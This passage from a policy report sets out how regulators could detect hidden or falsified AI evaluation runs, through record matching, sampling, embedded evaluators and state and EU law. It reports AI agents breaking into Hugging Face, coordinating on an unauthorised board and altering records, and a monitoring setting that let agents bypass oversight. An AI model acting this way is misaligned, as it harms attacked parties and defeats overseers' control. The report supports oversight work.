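| Storage access log | When somebody opened the test questions, or saved or deleted a result | The developer may not have switched it on, or may keep it only briefly |
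| Code history | Changes to the questions, settings or scoring, and who made them | Staff can rewrite it, or run code that they never saved to it |
| Invoices from expert markers | How many answers the experts marked | None exist if software does the marking |

A developer that declares three runs of the 200-question virus test should have paid its experts to mark 600 answers, so a bill for 800 needs an explanation. Someone who hides a run will probably remember to remove it from the evaluation logs but may overlook the payment records.

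The developer controls all of these records except bills that come directly from a cloud provider. The inspectors can reduce the risk of tampering by asking different teams for the records at the same time, before anyone can alter them to match.

### Matching the records to the declared runs

Suppose the developer has declared all nine logs from the virus test, including the crashes and short trials. The scheduler lists twelve jobs that loaded the model and opened the file of questions. The storage log shows that the file was opened fourteen times. Twelve of these match the jobs, and the other two were employees reading the file.

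Three of the twelve jobs have no declared log. One stopped before the evaluation program had started. Another was a different team's check of an older copy of the model. The third ran for 38 minutes, about as long as each of the complete runs, and someone deleted its log the next morning. The inspectors should concentrate on that job, although the deletion may have been innocent.

Inspectors can also check declared runs against the scheduler's records. A declared run with no entry in the scheduler may have used machines that the scheduler does not cover, or it may never have happened.

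A computer can compare job numbers and times for the whole list in seconds, so inspectors have no reason to sample for this part. Sampling is for work that needs a person, such as opening a job's settings and output to find out what it was, which is necessary because a job labelled "debug" may be a full evaluation.

### Which list to sample from

An inspector who samples runs from the developer's list can check whether those runs are real and whether the developer described them correctly, but the sample cannot include runs the developer left off the list. If a developer made 42 runs and declared 40, an inspector could verify all 40 and learn nothing about the other two. Financial auditors have the same problem, so besides checking the accounts against receipts to find invented transactions, they trace receipts to the accounts to find missing ones.

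To find undeclared runs, the inspector has to sample entries from the independent record. If a share *f* of the entries are undeclared runs, the probability that *n* random draws include none of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Undeclared share of the record | Entries needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
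| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared run, an inspector needs to open a random sample of entries whose size is roughly three divided by the undeclared share. Finding none is therefore weak evidence of honesty. If an inspector opens 59 entries from a list of 1,000 and finds no undeclared runs, the list could still contain almost 50 without that result being very surprising.

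The formula assumes a very long record, which matters little when a developer hides runs routinely but a lot when it hides only one. In a list of 400 evaluation jobs with a single undeclared run, the inspector would have to open 380 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Deleting one run may be enough to bring a developer's result below a danger threshold. For the few tests that decide whether a model is safe to release, the inspector should therefore open every job that accessed the questions rather than a sample.

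The number of jobs an inspector needs to sample depends on how many other jobs are in the record. If 20,000 jobs loaded the model before its release and ten were undeclared evaluations, the inspector would need to draw more than 5,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Limiting the list to jobs that opened a file of test questions might reduce it to 200, in which case 51 draws would be enough. The inspector should choose the filter, because the developer may have falsified its own labels. A second sample, taken from the jobs the filter removed, would help show whether it missed any evaluations.

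The inspector also has to recognise an undeclared run when one is drawn. If undeclared runs make up 5% of the records, an inspector who recognises every one has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 59 draws. An inspector who recognises them only half the time would have a 78% chance, and would need 119 draws to reach 95%.

### Interviews and reruns

The inspectors should question staff after the matching, when they know which jobs need explaining. They should speak separately, and preferably on the same day, to the engineer who started the jobs, the person who scored the answers and the manager who received the result. Before showing them any records, the inspectors should ask all three how often the team ran the test, who saw the first score and who decided which runs to report.

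Interviews are useful mainly because staff can explain why something was deleted, which the files seldom record. An answer that contradicts the scheduler's logs matters more than one that contradicts a colleague, because honest colleagues often remember events differently.

Inspectors rerun evaluations last, because by then they will know which runs to repeat. On the premises, they can watch the job start and compare the hash of the weights it loads with a hash from the original run, if the developer recorded one. This is better evidence of which model is answering than any test through a remote interface.

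Inspectors should repeat the undeclared runs as well as the declared ones. The log of the 38-minute job is gone, but the scheduler and the code history may have kept its settings. If a rerun with those settings scores 66%, the inspectors will know that the developer had tried settings under which the model probably does better than the reported 58%, though they still won't know the deleted score. The regulator can then use the higher figure.

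### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited in two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three investigators wanted to find out what the agents had done and why, and did not suspect OpenAI of falsifying anything. But they needed much of the access that an inspector of evaluation records would need, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how much of it they got.

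The inspection was originally planned for two days on the premises, but OpenAI extended it to six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. For the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, each recording the work of one agent. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in, so they were a poor guide to how many other agents had been involved. The reviewers asked how OpenAI had built the set and pointed out in a draft that it was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board on which the attack was organised. Reviewers can judge a rule like that more easily than they can tell what a long list of suspicious keywords has missed.

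The reviewers then tested whether the larger set was complete. OpenAI had also given them a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of that activity.

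The reviewers were right to start from the board rather than the transcripts. But even if they had traced all 100 messages in their sample, up to about 3% of the board's messages, or some 1,900, could plausibly have come from agents outside the set. The sample was also unlikely to include an agent that wrote only a few messages.

The board was not a fully independent record either, because OpenAI had made the copy on 20 July, nine days before the reviewers arrived, and supplied both sides of the comparison. The models had also altered some of the records, though the reviewers found only small changes that were easy to spot.

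The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question or rerun the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution, but a developer could also withdraw a model to prevent a rerun. A regulator could require the developer to keep a sealed copy that inspectors can test under supervision.

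Interviews went better. The reviewers asked to speak to the researchers investigating the incident and talked to nine of them in some depth.

OpenAI set the dates that the reviewers could examine. The review covered only late June to mid-July, although OpenAI said agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the subjects that the agreement excluded, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. The reviewers' private report had more than 100 extracts of the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

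The amount of material also limited the review, and more permissions would not have helped. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three reviewers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using about $400,000 in free credits. Sol was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, such as omitting a large amount of data from an early chart, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. An inspector looking for deliberate falsification should bring a model from another company.

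The reviewers praised OpenAI for being helpful throughout, but their access depended on what the company chose to give them. If it had refused their second request for data, they would have had six days in its offices, or perhaps only two, with a set of transcripts they knew was incomplete.

### Whether a visit helps when the records are in the cloud

When evaluation records are in cloud storage, an inspector at the developer's office reads them through a login that would work equally well from the regulator's office. This raises the question of what an on-site visit adds.

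The objection is right that much of the procedure doesn't require inspectors to be on site. Preserving logs, collecting and matching records, and rerunning tests all require permission, but can be done remotely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have tested developers' unreleased internal models through an ordinary API. In METR's pilot study in early 2026, all four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

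Charnock and colleagues use *embedded assessment* to mean that independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They accept that evaluators could in theory have the same access remotely, as many employees do. A developer could give remote evaluators search rights and access to internal documents, code, dashboards and the company's chat system.

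Working on site also lets the developer show sensitive material more safely. A remote evaluator's login can be stolen and used from anywhere, whereas a developer can control a company laptop in a locked room. Banks supervised by the European Central Bank give inspectors a secured office and read-only access to their systems. A developer may be willing to show more in such a room, even if a remote login could display the same material. Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation in March 2025 as "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". A year later, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic with access to part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents.

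People on the premises also find things by chance. They may see an undeclared test on a screen or overhear a conversation about one. Ranbaxy's refrigerators were found this way. Chance findings are hard to plan for, and there is no good estimate of how often they happen at AI companies.

A visit also makes private conversation easier, because an employee can speak to an inspector in person without leaving a message on the company's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, staff may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have not raised with management. Staff can also report concerns without a visit, as Cetero's whistleblower did by telephone.

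The inspector can also check whether the remote login hides any files. To a remote reviewer, a folder hidden by permissions looks the same as one that does not exist. On the premises, an inspector can sit beside an administrator, have them run the same search from their own account as was run from the remote login, and compare the number of files. This could also be done over video, but the company could more easily choose the account or end the call. If the developer owns its data centres, someone also has to visit them to compare the list of chips with the machines.

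No study appears to separate the effect of location from the effect of access. By the reasoning above, access matters more for finding undeclared runs. A regulator that can obtain either access permissions or a site visit, but not both, should ask for the permissions. It should add a visit, if it can, when it needs to question staff or when the developer refuses to let sensitive records leave the building.

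### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised and done

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to letting evaluators in, according to Charnock and colleagues, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised that his company would give independent evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic began with six METR employees, who received desks and equipment in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. METR has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories it defined in advance,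 such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic has also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI took longer and has offered less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped".

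Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

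| Arrangement | People and length | Main access | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the system for monitoring AI agents | Finished |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Three people, six days | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Finished |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, continuing | Internal tools, documents and staff | Under way |
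| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Agreed in November |
| METR at OpenAI | Length not announced | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | Agreed in November |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected evaluations, past transcripts and a handful of models | Due to start in early December |

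Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's pilot comes closest to an inspection of evaluation evidence, because its staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. But OpenAI selects the tests and decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce's published terms do not mention job schedulers or storage logs. With that access, Transluce can judge the quality of the tests it sees but cannot find out whether OpenAI ran others. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a regulator could use that list when deciding what to demand.

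All these arrangements are voluntary, and none involves a government inspector with the legal power to enter. They show that developers can host outsiders without stopping work, but not what an inspector would find at a company that was hiding something.

### The case for and against evaluators on the inside

The main argument for embedded evaluators is timing. Outside tests have usually covered the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Timing also matters for records, since an evaluator who is present during testing can see runs as they happen instead of reconstructing them months later from a scheduler.

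Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Even a well-designed arrangement has drawbacks, and some measures that reduce one make another worse.

Developers worry most about their secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after a review has ended. The severity ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, and Google supported the project. The risks are still plausible. For example, a visitor who learns how a developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor without copying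 any files.

Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, logs of what evaluators open, checks on notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With a similar rule, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor.

Some of these safeguards would weaken an inspection. Few employees will admit in front of an escort that they hid a run, and a developer that logs every file the inspector opens can see what the inspector suspects. International nuclear inspectors are limited to agreed points within declared sites. A similar limit at an AI company would keep inspectors out of the places where an undeclared run is most likely to be. Waiting periods and checks on outgoing notes protect secrets without restricting the search,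 so a regulator should prefer them.

Staff time is a smaller problem for developers than for evaluators. A developer has to vet the visitors, issue equipment, negotiate terms and answer questions, much as it would for new employees. Evaluators are scarcer, and METR alone has six people at Anthropic and two planned assessments at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs, but do not estimate either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

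Independence is harder to protect when evaluators need to be invited back. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation apart from free credits. But it disclosed that it knew while working that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting investigators in, and that this influenced some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right to return would have less reason to make such allowances.

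More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that tries to limit these pressures. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company they evaluate, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The OpenAI pilots meet these conditions only in part. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff and can stop it from publishing results about models used only internally. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

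Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. If the finding is a missing evaluation run, however, the delay gives the developer time to prepare an explanation, so inspectors should secure copies of the records before disclosing the finding.

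The presence of evaluators may also change what employees write and say. If staff know that outsiders can read the company's chat, some will move awkward discussions to phone calls, leaving later inspectors fewer records to search. Nobody has measured how common this is, and it would be difficult to measure because there is no record of the messages employees decide not to write.

OpenAI's rules add a more direct obstacle. If an employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring confirmation is defensible, since an employee may be mistaken and Apollo may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Requiring the team to involve OpenAI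 does more damage, because an employee who knows about a deleted run would have to let the company find out before explaining it to Apollo. Insiders alerted the FDA in the Able and Cetero cases. A regulator should give employees a way to reach its inspectors that the company cannot monitor.

What evaluators learn may also end up in court. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues point out that while assessments are voluntary, only developers that agree to them face this risk. That may lead careful developers to offer less access, or none.

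## Deciding when to inspect and with what powers

An on-site inspection takes scarce expert time and interrupts the work of a developer that has probably falsified nothing. Before sending inspectors, a regulator should estimate how much it has already learned from remote review and how much harm an undetected falsification could do.

### A worked example with invented figures

Nobody knows how often developers falsify evidence or how often a remote review would notice, so every rate in this example is invented. Suppose 2% of submissions contain falsified evidence, and remote review flags 30% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 20 are false and 980 are honest. Reviewers flag 6 of the false ones and 49 of the honest ones, so a flagged submission has about an 11% chance (6 in 55) of being false. They pass the other 945, of which 14 (about 1.5%) are false.

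A pass therefore lowers the probability of falsification only from 2% to 1.5%. A flag raises it more than fivefold, but about eight in nine flagged developers are honest. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Flags per 1,000 submissions | Chance of falsification after a flag | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% of submissions are false | 51 | 3% | 0.4% |
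| 10% of submissions are false | 75 | 40% | 7.6% |
| Review flags 60% of false submissions | 61 | 20% | 0.9% |
| Review flags 1% of honest submissions | 16 | 38% | 1.4% |
| Review flags 5% of false submissions | 50 | 2% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms makes a flag much more informative but hardly changes how informative a pass is. A pass becomes more reassuring only if reviewers catch more false submissions. The last row describes a cleanly deleted run, which reviewers flag no more often than an honest submission, so neither a flag nor a pass is evidence of whether a run was deleted.

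A visit is worth making if it costs less than the probability of falsification multiplied by the chance that inspectors find it and by the harm that finding it would prevent. Suppose a visit costs $1 million, near the bottom of the range Brundage and colleagues expect for an audit lasting several months, and inspectors find 80% of falsifications. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes in its definition of a catastrophe a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If exposing a false report cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points, it would prevent $20 million of expected harm. The visit would then break even at a 6.25% probability of falsification, so the regulator should visit only the flagged developers. If exposure cut the chance by ten points, the break-even probability would be 1.25%, and the regulator should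 also visit the developers that passed.

The stakes of the test can therefore matter more than the result of the desk review. Under these assumptions, visiting the 55 flagged developers would uncover about five falsifications, at about $11 million per falsification. Visiting the other 945 would uncover about eleven more, at about $84 million each. Visiting those 945 would be a poor use of money for a claim about ordinary software errors, but could be reasonable for a claim about pandemic viruses.

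The calculation leaves out both the burden a visit puts on the developer and the honest mistakes that inspectors can find. In March 2026, METR examined Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found that changing a single software setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring entirely, as Charnock and colleagues report. Nobody had falsified anything, but any claim that the monitoring covered all such activity would have been wrong.

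An inspection that finds nothing does not rule out falsification. Inspectors who find 80% of falsifications would miss about one of the six cases among the flagged developers. If a flagged developer passed inspection, the probability that it had falsified evidence would be 2.4%, slightly higher than before anyone reviewed its files.

Few companies build frontier models, so a regulator might receive 20 submissions a year instead of 1,000. At the invented rates, it would flag about one submission a year and receive a falsified one every two or three years. It would need decades to learn the true rates from its own cases, and it should not treat a few years without detecting falsification as proof that its methods work.

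### What should prompt a visit

Most statistical flags are false alarms, so the regulator should usually request more records before it visits. It should order the developer to preserve its logs before making that request.

Incidents are a stronger reason to inspect, but the regulator has to hear about them. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois will allow 72 hours. Both states define such incidents narrowly, and a deleted evaluation run would not count. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

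Charnock and colleagues suggest other events that could lead to a review, including a large increase in a model's capabilities, access to new tools, changes to monitoring, and the failure of a safety control. They acknowledge that outsiders often cannot see these events and would depend on the developer to report them. A regulator could reduce that dependence by also reviewing developers after events it can observe, such as a product launch, a lawsuit, or another company's report that an AI agent has attacked it.

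Random selection does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. In the example, if a developer hid a run so well that its files looked honest, reviewers would flag the developer 5% of the time, and inspectors would catch it 4% of the time overall. If the regulator also inspected a random tenth of the developers that passed review, the chance of catching this developer would rise to almost 12%.

A 12% chance of a fine may still be too low to deter anyone if the penalty is small. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 12% chance of one fine costs the developer about $120,000 on average. The fine applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them. Several violations could multiply the fine, and a scandal could cost far more.

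Random visits also give the regulator its only unbiased estimate of how common falsification is, though a rough one. If inspectors made 30 random visits and found no falsification, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

Visits on a fixed timetable are easier to plan, but they give a developer time to tidy its documents. If the developer chooses when to invite reviewers, it may do so when it expects a good result. Surprise visits avoid both problems, though the drug figures are too limited to show how much surprise helps. Charnock and colleagues point out that AI companies may need time to prepare for visitors. A regulator could complete the vetting and prepare the equipment at the start of each year, then draw the dates at random.

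A credible report from an employee can outweigh all the other evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that employees report 20% of falsifications and make credible but mistaken reports about 0.5% of honest submissions. A report would then raise the probability of falsification from 2% to about 45%. If the remote review had found nothing wrong, the probability would still be about 38%, provided the report and the review are independent evidence. A regulator should therefore not dismiss a tip because the files show nothing wrong, particularly if the tip is about a deleted run.

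### Four levels of assurance

Once a regulator decides to inspect, it must decide how deeply. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, and some internal documents. | Standard tests and the documents showed no glaring problem in one system | Any intentional concealment |
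| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to models' inner workings, samples of test logs, computing records and interviews. | The company ran the sampled evaluations as it described | Long-running concealment and problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision. | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
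| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice visits and several independent teams. | The company's claims hold even if it has been trying to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers had never considered |

AAL-4 is the level designed to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 to catch most concealment, but write that a very skeptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. Lower levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud, although AAL-2 should expose some cherry-picking of favourable results, but only if the discarded results are in the records the auditor samples.

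Hidden evaluation runs are harder to detect than large hidden training runs. At AAL-3, auditors can rule out large undisclosed training runs because those, unlike the virus test, use enormous amounts of computing. Brundage and colleagues expect only AAL-4 audits to detect relatively small hidden jobs in which a finished model answers questions, as it does in an evaluation.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. METR's continuing access at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2. METR can see much more than a sample of documents, but it has no published right to examine every system, and there is no sign of tamper-evident logging across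 the company.

A regulator can investigate one suspicious score without requiring AAL-4 for the entire company, by examining every job that loaded the model and opened the test questions. This narrow scope risks what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an inspector could show that the virus test of the public model was honest while an internal version with broader permissions went untested.

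### What officials may demand

In December 2026, no state or EU law on frontier AI clearly gives officials everything an inspection needs. The table compares four of them.

| Law | Demand raw records | Test the model | Enter premises | Punish false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through requests for information | Yes, with access up to an employee's level or beyond | Not mentioned in the rules on model access | Fines for incomplete or misleading answers |
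| California, SB 53 | No, only summaries and incident reports | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No section devoted to it | No section devoted to it | No section devoted to it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | A private auditor can from 2028, but officials get a redacted report | Only if the auditor's work reasonably requires it | The developer may make the auditor work on site | Banned, with enforcement by two state bodies |

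The European Commission has the strongest powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls its power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because the other duties are hard to check without it. The Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

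The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allow officials to seek access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access that employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. This would hide the evaluators' suspicions from the developer, but it would also remove a record that could help trace a theft, so the Commission should keep its own log.

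Access to a model's hosting infrastructure does not include a right to enter a building, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation's access rules mention premises. Officials would also have trouble surprising a developer, because a request for access must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. Evaluators with full access could still test the model thoroughly, but the developer would have time to delete old logs.

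The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories ensure "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. This requirement does not itself give officials the power to inspect.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law gives officials no power to demand the evaluation logs behind these summaries. The attorney general can use other powers, as Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI, but that is an investigation by lawyers, not a routine check.

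SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that ran the virus test ten times and published only the lowest score might break this rule even though the score was real. No court appears to have decided such a case. The attorney general would have to learn about the other nine runs and then rebut any claim that the developer had honestly regarded them as trial runs.

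New York's law will have the same ban, with the same good-faith exception, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the maximum fines. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to Davis Polk.

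None of the ten section titles listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to inspections or model testing. One covers rulemaking power, so the new office may be able to ask for more than the law requires. Whether it could ask for raw evaluation records depends on the limits of that power and how the office uses it.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosures, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. These materials could include evaluation logs if the auditor asks for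 them.

The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These measures protect secrets, but without a copy or a hash of a log, the auditor cannot show later that somebody changed it. The law would be more useful against falsification if it let the auditor record hashes.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce the law, and that private citizens cannot sue under it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate in all of them. If so, that standard relies heavily on what developers choose to write in their summaries.

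Congress has not passed a law to fill the gap. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which a federal centre would license private organisations to assess frontier models. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to have a licensed organisation assess them every six months.

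In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news outlet Transformer compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would come closest of the three to on-site inspection by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

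### Protection for employees who report

The FDA depended on employees at Able and Cetero, and officials without the power to inspect depend on them even more. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but does not have to be right. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

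SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the virus test would probably qualify, but an administrator who notices that somebody has deleted the test's log might not. Employees who don't qualify must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The new protection also applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, so it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

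Contact with METR became part of a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

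The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although dealing with METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control how employees share secrets with outsiders, even those it has invited in. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about contact with an evaluator may stop talking to evaluators, whatever the company intended. California's SB 53 requires judges to consider this kind of chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to grant a temporary order against a developer.

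An employee in California who knows about a hidden run currently has clearer protection when telling the attorney general than when telling METR. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Developers would object that this lets employees pass secrets to private organisations, so the protection should cover only evaluators bound by strict confidentiality rules.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee every month and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused. An internal channel helps fix mistakes, but a report of deliberate deletion may warn the person who did it. Employees can use a state hotline instead. The law offers them no reward like the one Ranbaxy's whistleblower received.

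The other two states, New York and Illinois, differ on whistleblower protection. New York dropped it and mandatory audits from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included both. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, a year before the audits. Employees at a company with offices in several states may therefore need legal advice to know whether they can safely make a report.

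### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a hidden run may hesitate to report it if the developer is a client. In Illinois the developer will choose and pay the auditor. SB 315 forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the result. The lead auditor must also sign the report and disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff.

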